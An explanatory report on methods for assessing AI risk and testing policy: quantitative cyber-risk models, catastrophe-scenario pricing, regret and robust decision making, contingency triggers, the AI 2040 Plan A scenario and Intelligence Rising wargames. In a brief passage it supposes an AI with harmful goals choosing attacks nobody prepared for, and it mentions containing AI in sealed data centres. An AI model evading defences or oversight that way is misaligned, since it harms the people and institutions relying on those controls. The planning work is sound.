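In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. For now, comparisons within a model are more useful, for example to see which step a new defence should target. Other groups are building similar models. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* covers AI that helps criminals create self-spreading, data-destroying programs like WannaCry and NotPetya. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Yuan and Murphy (2026) use Bayesian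 networks to explore how much cyber risk is too much.

### Do multiplied guesses amount to a measurement?

A yearly loss of $60 million looks carefully calculated, even when every number behind it is a guess. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that people give numbers too much weight, especially precise-looking ones. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues argue that specific numbers are still worth publishing, because experts can then see exactly where they disagree.

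The modellers' main precedent is nuclear safety. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, their post on the forum LessWrong, describes a 1975 American study called WASH-1400, the first to estimate the risk from a nuclear reactor systematically in this way. Critics attacked its numbers, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that apparently minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators worried about, and the accident at Three Mile Island, also in 1979, began with such events. An imperfect model can therefore be useful for understanding causes, although one success doesn't show how often this happens.

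In the comments on the post, one critic argues that AI modellers should just ask experts for the total yearly damage. An expert can allow for anything she thinks important, whereas a model includes only what its builders put in. The modellers reply that narrow questions are easier to answer and that a standard textbook cites evidence for breaking big questions down. They also want to know which factors cause the risk, which a single total wouldn't show. They add that experts agree more readily on narrow questions, but the critic is unconvinced. He says that if experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about the model, and the organisers' choice of model hides this. The modellers think such experts may just be imagining different attacks.

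Neither side has tested its view on these models. The modellers say they would like to use the direct estimate to check the detailed one, but haven't had the time or money. Even one extra question would help. If the payments company's experts estimate the yearly loss at $150 million and its model gives $60 million, somebody should ask the experts what the model leaves out.

Comparing a model with real events would be a better test. The modellers plan to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out cyber tasks. One of their models also predicts a large rise in double-extortion ransomware, in which criminals lock and steal a victim's data, once AI can solve every task in the BountyBench benchmark. Security firms should be able to detect a rise that large, but it would be harder to prove that AI caused it, because defences and criminal habits would also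 be changing.

### When the steps affect one another

Multiplying the average chances of success at each step can give badly wrong answers. Suppose that half of the attempts on the payments company come from skilled criminals, who succeed at the three steps 35%, 50% and 80% of the time. The other half come from beginners, whose chances are 5%, 10% and 20%. The averages are 20%, 30% and 50%, as in the company's table, and multiplying them gives 3%. But skilled criminals complete 14% of their attempts and beginners 0.1%, so the true success rate is:

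(14% + 0.1%) / 2 ≈ 7%

The expected yearly loss is therefore $141 million, more than twice the $60 million estimate. The estimate based on averages is too low because anyone who has completed the first step is probably skilled, and so is likely to complete the others.

The SaferAI modellers avoid this error by asking for the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. In the example, the right answers are 20%, 45% and 78%, which multiply to 7%. The method still depends on experts answering that question rather than estimating the chance for the average attacker.

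Even when the question is asked this way, the SaferAI models treat the number of attackers as independent of the success rate, although an easier crime should attract more criminals. If AI raised the success rate of attacks on the company to 3%, and word of this increased the attempts from 40 to 60, the expected loss would be $90 million instead of $60 million. The LessWrong critic expects attacks to multiply if they become very profitable, but also expects companies to improve their defences as losses grow. The modellers accept both points and say the biggest drawback of their models is probably that they are static.

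The modellers could link the quantities using copulas, functions that describe how uncertain values move together. But experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and the modellers aren't sure these extra guesses would improve the result. It would be easier to run the model with 40 attempts and again with 60, and publish both results.

The Poisson calculation also assumes that attackers don't learn. Touzet and colleagues point out that someone who has failed with 100 phishing messages knows more when writing the next one. Treating the attempts as independent would then underestimate the chance that one eventually works.

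### The paths that nobody modelled

The company's scenario includes only one way to steal the money. If criminals could also bribe an employee, and this worked in 2% of attempts regardless of whether the first method failed, the chance that at least one method succeeds would be:

1 − (1 − 0.03) × (1 − 0.02) ≈ 4.9%

A model that leaves out bribery gives it a probability of zero. Modellers can allow for forgotten paths with a "leak" term, a small extra chance of success by some route that isn't in the model. A leak of 1% would raise the company's expected loss from $60 million to about $79 million. The leak is very hard to estimate, as is the catch-all entry in Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios.

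The SaferAI models set this term to zero. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues say they did this for simplicity and don't claim to have included every path. They also admit that their choice of scenarios favours familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent using an AI-written worm against self-driving cars. They think this may be justified for the next 12 months, when such attacks probably make up little of the total risk. That is reasonable for setting this year's fraud budget, but much less so for a government planning for 2030 or for anyone worried about extreme losses. Their method probably underestimates extreme losses, which they recommend modelling separately.

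### Catastrophes that haven't happened

Insurers have long had to price disasters with no record of similar ones. Since the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, American insurers have had to estimate losses from attacks that have never happened. A 2024 request for such estimates described a car bomb that spreads radioactive material in central Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and specified the street corner, the wind direction and the districts affected. Insurers then estimated what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

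If a scenario names a specific location, an insurer can look up which of its customers have buildings in the area. It couldn't do that for a scenario as vague as "a terrorist attack on an American city". *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for AI, with a permanent process for generating new catastrophe scenarios and estimating their cost.

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined yet. An event can move from unimagined to imagined when somebody writes it down, and then to observed if it happens. An analyst who relies only on past losses gives the other two groups no weight. They link this to what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

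An agency (such as an insurer, a non-profit or part of government) writes a detailed story of one AI catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, people who assess risks for insurers, estimates how likely the catastrophe is and how much it would cost. As new events occur, they also revise their estimates for catastrophes that have already happened. The agency adds up the estimates, publishes them with the story, and starts on the next story.

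Each story specifies who acts, what they do, in what order and in what circumstances. Ideally it also has a point where a different action would have prevented the loss, so that planners know where to intervene. In the transport ministry's port scenario, for example, the terminals could have installed the software update before Christmas instead of after.

The American terrorism request is mainly for loss estimates, whereas Carpenter and colleagues also want a probability. Insurers' experience with the Atlanta scenario is therefore a precedent only for estimating losses, which is probably the easier half of the work.

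### The mathematics of dark speculation

The underlying model is a compound Poisson process. Catastrophes arrive at random with an average rate of λ a year, and the *i*th one causes a loss Zᵢ. If N(t) catastrophes have happened by time *t*, the total loss is:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

The payments company's thefts are a simple case in which every Z is $50 million. In general, if losses have an average of ξ and a standard deviation of σ, then in one year:

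expected loss = λξ

variance = λ(σ² + ξ²)

With AI help, the standard deviation of the company's yearly loss is √(1.2 × 50²), or about $55 million, almost as much as the expected loss. Carpenter and colleagues' full model also includes a steady trend and small random changes, but their process covers only sudden losses.

An analyst can estimate the annual frequency of observed catastrophes, λ, by dividing the number of events by the number of years, and the expected loss per event, ξ, by averaging the losses. Underwriters supply both numbers for catastrophes that have been imagined but not observed. The combined estimate leaves out catastrophes that have been neither observed nor imagined.

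Carpenter and colleagues compare this estimate with that of an analyst who doesn't speculate systematically and so notices only a share πₖ of each imagined risk *k*. Her estimate of the expected yearly loss is too low by:

Σ (1 − πₖ) λₖ ξₖ

Suppose the agency has written three stories. The underwriters give them yearly chances of 1%, 0.5% and 0.2%, and losses of $1 billion, $4 billion and $20 billion. Their expected yearly losses are $10 million, $20 million and $40 million, a total of $70 million. An analyst who accounts for only 30% of each risk leaves out $49 million of that total. She also underestimates how much losses vary from year to year.

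The comparison also shows that speculation is most valuable early on and when the ordinary analyst would be slow to notice the risks. The agency should continue only while the next story is worth more than it costs to write and price. A story can be valuable because it improves the estimate, suggests ways to prevent the loss, or keeps future options open. A more detailed story costs more, but it can reduce the error in the underwriters' estimates of the damage.

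The $49 million shortfall, however, is measured against the underwriters' estimate, not the true figure. The model assumes that random errors in their loss estimates average out to zero. Suppose the underwriters gave every story five times its true probability. The true total would be $14 million a year, so their estimate of $70 million would be $56 million too high, while the ordinary analyst's $21 million would be only $7 million too high. Carpenter and colleagues say that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. That may be right when the bias affects which stories people tell, but it is wrong when the numbers are biased enough.

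If the storytellers and underwriters are both too anxious, a regulator could restrict AI because of a false estimate. This is more likely in the early rounds, when a single story has more influence on the average. Keeping the two groups apart helps, because the underwriters can give a frightening story a very low probability, but they have to become more sceptical as the stories become more exaggerated. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments give some reason for concern here, since even professional forecasters fell for the conjunction fallacy.

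Other assumptions make the model easier to work with but are doubtful for AI:

- **Catastrophes arrive independently.** In reality, one newly discovered software flaw could lead to a series of attacks, and a damaged power grid could cause a financial crisis. Carpenter and colleagues say that they could adapt the model and that speculation would still help. The expected loss is still the sum of the parts when catastrophes are linked, but a year with several of them becomes much more likely.
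- **Average losses are finite, and decision-makers care only about averages.** A government will usually pay extra to avoid ruin, so it also needs to know the chance of the worst losses.
- **Stories don't change the risk.** Criminals could learn from a published story. An AI with harmful goals might also avoid the attacks that people had prepared for and choose one that nobody had imagined. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories secret, but then fewer people could correct them.

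### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the AI Act, commits its signatories to much of this work. It singles out four "systemic" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Measure 2.2 requires signatories to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. Measure 3.3 requires them to model the risk using those scenarios and methods at least as good as the state of the art, and Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

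The Code accepts a qualitative score as well as a number, so a developer could rate a risk as "moderate" without giving a probability or a loss in euros. This is sensible where the evidence is too weak for a percentage. But in the method paper, Murray and colleagues object that a word like "significantly" is hard to prove wrong, whereas people can check a predicted tenfold rise in damage against later losses.

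Developers send their risk reports to the European Commission's AI Office, and the Code requires them to publish only summaries, and only where needed. Outsiders can therefore see more of the advice companies receive than of the risk models they build. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) that companies set out the sequence of steps in an attack and state their main assumptions. Companies that follow this advice will have a scenario, but to complete the risk model they will still need to estimate how likely each step is and how much damage would result.

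Regulators in other industries use such estimates. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Touzet and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit that modeling, and regulators compare the results with a limit policymakers have set in advance.

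A regulator would also have to decide how much of the total risk the modelled scenarios represent. Suppose it would accept $10 billion a year in extra cybercrime losses caused by AI, and the nine SaferAI scenarios cover half of the risk. The limit for those nine would then be $5 billion. If they cover only a fifth, the limit would be $2 billion.

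## Testing policies against scenarios

A ministry can use a loss estimate to work out how much to spend on preventing a danger. It still has to choose a policy, which may have to work in futures where nobody can estimate the losses. Planners can stress-test a policy by checking how it performs in each scenario, including those that the people who wrote it did not expect.

### A stress test for the ports

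Suppose the transport ministry wants every container terminal to be able to work on paper for a week after an attack. Before the test, officials write down the assumptions on which the policy depends:

- staff on every shift know the paper system;
- a manager will order the switch to paper in time;
- paper can handle enough containers to keep shops supplied;
- ships can use other ports in the meantime.

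They then imagine an attack in each of the UK's five 2026 scenarios and record which assumption fails. The results might look like this:

| Scenario | What happens | Failed assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | The terminal switches to paper and keeps working | None |
| Open Frontier | Attackers with open models close several ports in the same week | Ships can use other ports |
| Augmented Growth | An economic boom has raised traffic far beyond what clerks can handle | Paper can handle enough containers |
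| Transformation Economy | AI has replaced the clerks | Staff know the paper system |
| Take-Off | AI has replaced the clerks, and managers approve its advice to stay online | Staff know the paper system; a manager orders the switch |

The assumption about staff fails in two scenarios, so the ministry starts there. It could require terminals to keep a minimum number of trained clerks and to practise twice a year with the computers off. It could also let a manager switch to paper against the AI system's advice. Officials then run the revised policy through all five scenarios again. The Open Frontier failure will remain, because no rule for a single terminal can keep other ports open. The ministry needs a separate plan for that failure, such as holding larger stocks of medicine.

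Officials who like a policy can usually imagine it working, so they should define failure before the test, for example as handling less than 40% of normal traffic on the third day. They should also ask someone with no stake in the policy to write what happens in the scenario.

### What the UK government recommends

The Government Office for Science gives departments six prompts for reading each scenario. Departments consider how they would meet their objectives, what they should monitor, where their plan fails, which scenario would be best for the UK, and how people elsewhere would see it. They also ask whether their own proposal makes some scenarios more likely. For example, a subsidy for office automation might do well in the Transformation Economy scenario and also help to bring it about.

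The Office also recommends testing plans against three kinds of shock: a policy that people expected to work fails, a trend stops, or something unexpected happens. For the first, it suggests that safety checks agreed with AI companies might fail because nobody can evaluate a general AI across all its uses. Its example of an unexpected event is every country supporting the same safety standards. Even this good news could upset a plan if a department had just paid for a national system of checks that the shared standards made redundant.

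According to the Office, departments across government have used its scenarios to stress-test policies. In its case study, the Department of Health and Social Care chose the three scenarios with the most capable AI and extended each further into the future. The department compared their effects on patients, staff, equity and the UK's dependence on foreign suppliers, then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about whether the scenarios were credible. The case study explains this procedure well, but it doesn't name a policy the department changed as a result. To judge whether the test improved anything, a reader would need the plan from before and after the test, with the reason for each change.

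By leaving out Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the department also gave up the chance to learn whether a plan would waste money if AI progress slowed, or whether hospitals would need more protection from attackers with cheap open models.

### Comparing policies by regret

Pass and fail marks are enough when one policy passes in every future. More often, each policy is best in some future. Suppose the transport ministry is now choosing between fast software updates (A), updates with a paper backup (B), and a separate offline control system for every terminal (C). Officials score each policy in three futures, counting its cost and the trade it saves. A policy's regret, shown in brackets, is the gap between its score and the best score in that future.

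| Policy | Attacks stay rare | Attacks become common | Mass attacks close many ports | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: updates | 10 (0) | 6 (1) | 0 (9) | 9 |
| B: updates and paper | 7 (3) | 7 (0) | 5 (4) | 4 |
| C: offline systems | 2 (8) | 5 (2) | 9 (0) | 8 |

B is the cautious choice because the ministry can never regret it by more than 4 points. But if the three futures have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the expected scores favour A:

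A: 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.8

B: 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.8

C: 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 9 = 3.6

Advisers will dispute the 10%, so the ministry should work out how high it would have to be to change the decision. Call the probability of mass attacks *p*, and suppose that rare attacks remain twice as likely as common ones. Over those two futures, A averages about 8.67 points and B averages 7. Including mass attacks, the expected scores are:

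A: 8.67 × (1 − *p*)

B: 7 × (1 − *p*) + 5*p*

The two are equal when *p* is 25%. Above that B is better, and above 50% C overtakes B.

As with the yearly hospital audit, a threshold is more useful than a disputed point estimate because it lets advisers see whether their disagreement affects the choice. If one puts the chance at 2% and another at 15%, they can both choose A. If they say 10% and 40%, they only need to settle whether the chance is above 25%. They also know what to do if new evidence later moves the estimate across the threshold.

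The threshold is only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate it. If rare and common attacks were equally likely, it would fall to about 17%. If the paper backup scored 3 in a mass attack instead of 5, the original threshold would rise to about 36%. A careful ministry would publish the range and say which assumption affects the threshold most.

Choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest also has faults. This method ignores probability, so it would favour B even if mass attacks had a one-in-a-million chance. The result can also depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose someone proposes policy D, which scores 0, 0 and 14. The best score in a mass attack is now 14, which raises B's largest regret to 9. C's stays at 8 and D's is 10, so C becomes the cautious choice, although nothing about B or C has changed. An official who wants C could get it by adding D to the list. Expected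 scores don't have this problem, which is a good reason to calculate them as well as regrets.

### Thousands of simulated futures

Three policies can be compared across three futures by hand, but a problem with twenty uncertain quantities needs a computer. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes methods for finding near-term policies that work acceptably across a vast range of plausible futures. The approach, called robust decision making, began at RAND in the early 1990s. Lempert and Popper recall working separately on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes, a computer scientist, was trying to work out how imperfect models could inform policy, particularly preparation for future wars.

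Planners build a model that calculates a policy's result under a set of assumptions, then run it with thousands of different sets. A search program looks for assumptions that the cases where the policy fails have in common. Planners revise the policy to deal with those conditions and run the model again.

For example, the ministry might simulate its paper backup in 10,000 futures and find that it fails in 1,500. The program finds that 1,200 of these failures occur among the 1,600 futures in which more than four terminals close at once and fewer than a third of the staff know the paper system. These two conditions cover 80% of the failures, and the policy fails in 75% of the futures that meet both. The ministry now has a scenario, "many closures, few trained staff", that came from the simulation rather than a workshop, and it can ask experts how likely that one scenario is. This reverses the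 usual order, in which planners write the scenarios before they have a policy to test.

*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) applies robust decision making to automation. Its economic model separates "horizontal" automation, which takes over tasks from people, from "vertical" automation, which improves processes that machines already run. Sytsma tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives in thousands of futures, varying the speed of automation, the gains in productivity and how far tasks depend on one another. For every goal, the best packages all strongly encouraged vertical automation. Whether to encourage horizontal automation as well depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads by itself. Sytsma suggests that governments wanting at least normal growth without much more inequality might moderately restrain horizontal automation.

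One of his measures, robustness, is the probability of reaching a goal across the simulated futures. This probability depends on which assumptions the modeller chose to vary and by how much, so a policy that succeeds in 80% of the runs doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of succeeding in the real world.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends scenario testing for choosing which emergency capabilities a government should fund. A broad set of AI scenarios would call for far more capabilities than any budget could cover. The paper gives two criteria for narrowing the list: whether a capability is useful across many futures, and whether it protects against the worst ones at low cost.

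The main objection is that nobody has a simulation of AI's course that others trust. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* reports that economic forecasts for AI differ by nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. Running one model thousands of times explores the uncertainty in its inputs, but it can't reveal what the model leaves out. For example, if an economic model contains no wars, no number of runs will show a war causing a policy to fail.

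In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) offer the method as an alternative to planning around a best-estimate future, so it doesn't need a model that predicts well. In slides for a conference at the research institute IIASA (2015), Lempert describes models that map assumptions onto consequences "without privileging any one set of assumptions". Planners can then treat disagreement between forecasters as a range of inputs. This works well when forecasters disagree about how large an effect will be, but much less well when they disagree about what could happen at all. The method therefore suits the ports, where the ministry can count terminals, ships and trained staff, better than the whole future of AI.

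### Twenty options for Europe

Other groups have looked for robust policies without simulating thousands of futures. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a July 2026 workshop where 46 people from AI companies, unions and other organisations mapped two very different futures, then looked for actions worth taking that year in either one. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* examines American debt and taxation under several combinations of faster growth, job losses and greater inequality.

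The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) did something similar for Europe in *AI Preparedness*, using five scenarios it had already built. The team began with more than forty possible policies. Evaluators rated each one for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across the scenarios. They also rated how confident they were in recommending it, and each chose a top ten. The team kept twenty policies that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to those with high confidence ratings and many top-ten votes.

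Six of the twenty recommendations are "very urgent". Europe should unify its capital markets, pay government AI experts nearly as much as companies do, and speed up permits for data centres. It should also use AI to defend critical infrastructure from cyberattack, make models harder to misuse, and fund basic safety research. The other fourteen include a jointly run European laboratory for advanced AI and tax systems that can survive large job losses.

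The entry on capital markets shows how the test works. CFG calls the policy critical in Big AI and Arms Race, where access to capital determines who can compete, and essential in Takeoff, where Europe would need to raise money quickly. In Plateau the policy is still valuable but less urgent. Although it is among the six, it has low political tractability and high difficulty, so it may not be easy to adopt.

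In its introduction, CFG calls the scorers "evaluators" but doesn't say who they were or how many took part. CFG flagged a policy as potentially controversial when at least three of them saw serious risks in particular scenarios. Without the total, readers can't tell whether three evaluators were a majority or a small minority.

CFG also used the same five scenarios to find the policies and to test them, which makes the test easier to pass. It had left out futures in which powerful open models spread without large-scale misuse, so research on preventing misuse was bound to look valuable. A second test against the UK or Canadian scenarios would be more convincing.

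Another weakness of the scoring is that evaluators rated the policies one at a time, although CFG warns governments not to pick and choose because some policies depend on others. The European laboratory, for instance, needs the computing power that faster permits are meant to provide. If CFG is right, the individual ratings overstate what a government would gain from adopting only some of the policies. CFG also prefers policies that work in every scenario to those that suit only one. That is sensible for a general programme, but it could exclude a cheap measure that matters only in the worst scenario. The second criterion in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* would keep such a measure.

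### Writing the story in which a policy works

In all these tests, analysts start with a future and ask how the policy would fare in it. The AI Futures Project proposed another approach, "scenario scrutiny", in October 2025. A policy's supporters write a story in which it makes the world better, and see where the story stops being plausible. At each step they ask what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone has already done whatever best serves their interests.

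The project found a gap in its own plans this way. Its writers wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. While writing the agreement, they realised that each country would need technology to check the other's compliance, and that much of it did not exist. They went back to an earlier point in the story and added a crash programme to develop it. The discovery also changed what they thought governments should do now.

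Scrutiny can also show that a goal lacks a plan for what follows. Many people say that the United States should beat China to AGI, but a writer whose scenario gets that far has to decide what the US government does next, when China might be only a year behind. The government could sabotage China's programme, sell China the technology or simply enjoy the economic growth, and each choice leads to a very different story.

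The project's writers are more critical of legal liability for AI developers. When they add it to the crisis in *AI 2027*, where a company must choose between running an AI it distrusts and losing its lead to China, they find that it changes nothing. They accept that liability might still help against malicious use, or as a small part of a larger package. Supporters of a small measure can use a modest version of the test by writing out the future they expect by default, adding the measure, and seeing how much they must change the story before the measure makes a difference.

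The project's writers consider a plausible success story only a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a builder must submit to bid for a contract. They admit that a busy official may not have time for a story, that readers can't tell which details the writers are sure of, and that everyone may become too attached to one future. They recommend proposing policies that would work in many other futures too.

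One reader objects in the comments that the equilibrium test assumes rational governments, when leaders often act on pride or whim. The writers partly anticipated this by allowing actors to behave against their interests if the story explains why. That is probably the best a writer can do, though a leader's whims are hard to plan for even when the explanation is good.

### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario that tests an entire strategy in this way. It presents the strategy, Plan A, as "what we think should happen, not what will happen". Superintelligence arrives in 2040 in the scenario, and the project thinks it would have arrived in 2030 without Plan A.

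Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the story, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the story's rules, the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their interests and try to thwart it when that benefits them. In the late 2020s, after several alarming advances, the president proposes to China that they regulate AI jointly. China accepts because it has similar worries, is losing the race and would prefer a tie.

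Neither side trusts the other, so each needs a way to catch the other cheating. Inspectors watch the few factories that can make advanced chips. The two governments trace existing chips through sales records and data centres' heavy electricity use, then move them to sites that both can audit. The authors estimate that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to give its owner a decisive advantage.

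The two countries can't wait indefinitely, because treaties collapse and better technology makes secret projects easier. In the early 2030s they let AI become more capable in agreed steps. In the mid-2030s they pause once AI matches the greatest human minds, keep it in sealed data centres, and use it to research how to make AI reliably share human goals.

The timetable depends heavily on inspectors finding 98.5% of the chips. If they found only 95%, a secret project would have more than three times as many chips. If the time it needed fell in proportion, from ten years to three, the long pause would favour whoever cheated.

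Critics have attacked other parts of the plan. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's LessWrong announcement, one argues that controlling chips won't be enough, because researchers might publish an algorithm so efficient that it produces superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wants governments to restrict what researchers may share, as they do with nuclear secrets. One person points out in reply that Plan A already includes significant attempts to slow progress on algorithms. One of the plan's authors adds that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Another commenter objects to the secrecy because, if only the two governments knew such an algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out, and inspections would no longer be enough to maintain the deal.

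Much of this disagreement is about how far progress depends on large amounts of computing power. One commenter estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress does. If the true share is much lower, counting chips gives far less protection than hoped.

Others want a slower plan. One commenter would restrict computing power heavily but allow algorithms to improve, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many futures. The authors also sketch a much longer halt, Plan S, which one of them says "might even be better than Plan A". So the detailed story shows how one plan could work, but not that it is better than the alternatives the authors worked out less fully.

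The political objection is harder to answer. A reader of the project's blog doubts that American leaders would connect AI policy with China, and asks why the government doesn't take over the AI companies, given how unpopular they are. Alexander's defence is that the story makes America wise by design, whereas the authors worked hard to make China's behaviour believable. Plan A is therefore a fair answer to what a wise government could achieve, but an unwise or distracted government needs a different plan, and testing Plan A can't produce one. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader also suspects that much of the story is too strange to persuade policymakers. The authors shared some of this concern. According to Alexander, they kept the auctions for distant galaxies out of the main text to avoid alarming officials in Washington.

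Plan A could also be the wrong policy if AI progresses slowly. Alexander concedes that if AI produces only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything" and none of it matters much. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten replies that it would matter, because the plan would have delayed useful inventions for nothing. The commenter is right that the plan has regret in that future, as policy C does when attacks stay rare. To decide whether to accept that regret, a government would need to estimate how much benefit the delay would lose and how likely rapid progress must be for the plan's benefits to outweigh that loss.

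Some parts of the plan, such as technology for verifying international agreements, are worth having even if the rest never happens. CFG's twenty options also include this technology, which Europe could offer as a neutral broker. CFG chose it by scoring policies across five futures, and the AI Futures Project found a need for it while trying to write a single treaty. CFG lists it as a long-term option, but Plan A needs it for the first agreement. Alexander says the technology would take one or two years to get ready, so a government that waited for a crisis before starting would have to negotiate without it.

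## From scenarios to contingency plans and exercises

A stress test can show the transport ministry that its paper backup fails when several ports close at once. Officials still need a contingency plan to settle who should notice the first closure, what that person should do next, and whether the law allows it. They rehearse the plan to find its faults before mistakes can cause harm.

### From a signpost to an order

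Planners can find signposts by asking what an outsider could have seen at each step of a scenario. In the ministry's port story, a gang buys a software flaw, gets into three terminals and later closes the port. The purchase is secret and the closure comes too late to be a warning, so the useful signposts lie between them. Ideally, a signpost is something that somebody already records. It should also be common in this scenario and rare in the others, so that planners can use it to update their probabilities.

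A trigger has to be more exact. Officials could argue for a month about whether attacks on ports are increasing, but not about whether two terminals have reported unexplained logins within seven days. The ministry then gives each trigger an action, an owner and a legal power. An invented plan might look like this:

| Trigger | Action | Owner | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier reports a serious flaw in the shared software | Terminals cut remote access for two days and check their paper kits | Ministry duty officer | A condition in each terminal's licence |
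| Two terminals report unexplained logins within seven days | All terminals install the update at once and put trained clerks on every shift | Head of port security | A direction under port security law |
| A terminal moves no containers for 24 hours | Ships go to other harbours and hospitals draw on reserve stocks | Transport minister | Emergency regulations |

Writing down the legal power for an action can change the plan. In the UK, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations, but only if existing law is inadequate, and the regulations lapse after 30 days. Such regulations might work for diverting ships, but they are far too slow for cutting off a terminal at three in the morning, so the ministry would have to put that power in the licences beforehand.

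Each action also needs a condition for ending it. Without one, the terminals will probably reconnect when the complaints get loud enough.

### Why the first response should be cheap

Suppose that a warning sign appears in 80% of real emergencies and in 5% of quiet quarters, and that an emergency begins in 1% of quarters. In 100 quarters, or 25 years, the ministry should expect one emergency and 99 quiet quarters:

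True alarms: 1 × 80% = 0.8

False alarms: 99 × 5% ≈ 4.95

Chance that an alarm is real: 0.8 / (0.8 + 4.95) ≈ 14%

About six in seven alarms are false, even though the sign catches most emergencies. An official who has heard only the 80% figure could easily assume that an alarm almost certainly means an emergency.

A 14% chance of a real attack can still justify acting. Suppose that cutting remote access for two days costs £1 million and would save £50 million in a real attack. The expected saving is £7 million, so the ministry should do it every time. Closing every terminal costs £100 million and would save £400 million, but the expected saving is only £56 million, so the ministry should wait. If a second sign of the same quality then appears, the chance of a real attack rises to 72% and the expected saving from closure to £288 million, so closing the terminals is worth the cost.

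The second sign has to be independent of the first, because two alarms from one monitoring tool may come from the same fault. The 1% rate is a guess. If emergencies really begin in 5% of quarters, the first alarm alone is right 46% of the time. Planners should therefore redo the calculation after any real incident.

Waiting for a second sign works only if the emergency is slow enough. In the earlier example of the national grid, the whole loss took four minutes or less, so the first response had to be automatic. Low-effort responses also stop working if staff start ignoring the alarms, which is a good reason to record how many alarms were false and to tell people why they had to respond anyway.

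### Rehearsing around a table

In a tabletop exercise, participants play the people who would have to act. For the port plan, they might be the minister, a terminal manager, the software supplier and the police. A facilitator describes the situation, gives them a fixed time to decide, then moves the clock forward for the next turn. Between turns, the facilitator adds new information, called an inject, such as a message from the supplier that criminals may have tampered with the update. The exercise ends with a debrief, in which the participants go over what they didn't know, what they had no authority to do and which instructions they misread.

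The ministry gains little from the debrief unless it gives each fault an owner and a deadline, then runs the exercise again.

Most tabletop exercises take a few hours. Full-scale wargames can run for a week and take up to a year to prepare, according to Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*. Their game, Intelligence Rising, is a tabletop exercise about the race to build advanced AI. Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, for a total of almost 200 hours of play.

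### What happened in 43 games of Intelligence Rising

Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policies, such as a treaty or a blockade, and decides which AI research to fund. It can keep these choices secret. The facilitator then works out the combined results of all the teams' moves, sometimes by rolling dice.

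Most games turned into a race. Governments usually reacted to problems from AI that companies had already released, and by the time they acted, the companies had moved on. Theft of AI secrets was one of the most common events, and it often caught a leading team by surprise near the end. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. A few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop AI jointly, but when the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, usually at least one cheated.

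In almost every game, the facilitators also gave the leading team an explicit chance to delay its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, and no team took it. Good endings nearly always required cooperation between rivals, and the best chances came from building trust over years and agreeing on strict checks.

These results are useful for finding weak points in a plan, but they are poor evidence of how likely a race is. Companies raced ahead in most of 43 games partly because Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game to produce that outcome unless governments acted early. Facilitators also observed that China nationalised companies more easily, but they had made American attempts pass extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or the courts.

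The record of the games is thin. Facilitators filled in a form after only 17 of them and wrote a report for the client after about a quarter. For the rest they relied on memory. The three had helped design the game, regularly exchanged lessons, and are also authors of the article, which acknowledges all of this. Their agreement with one another therefore adds little evidence.

The players were mostly from Europe and North America, and many already worked on AI or were training to. All five conference games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI is common. The finding that China behaved more predictably than the United States probably reflects how these players imagine the Chinese government.

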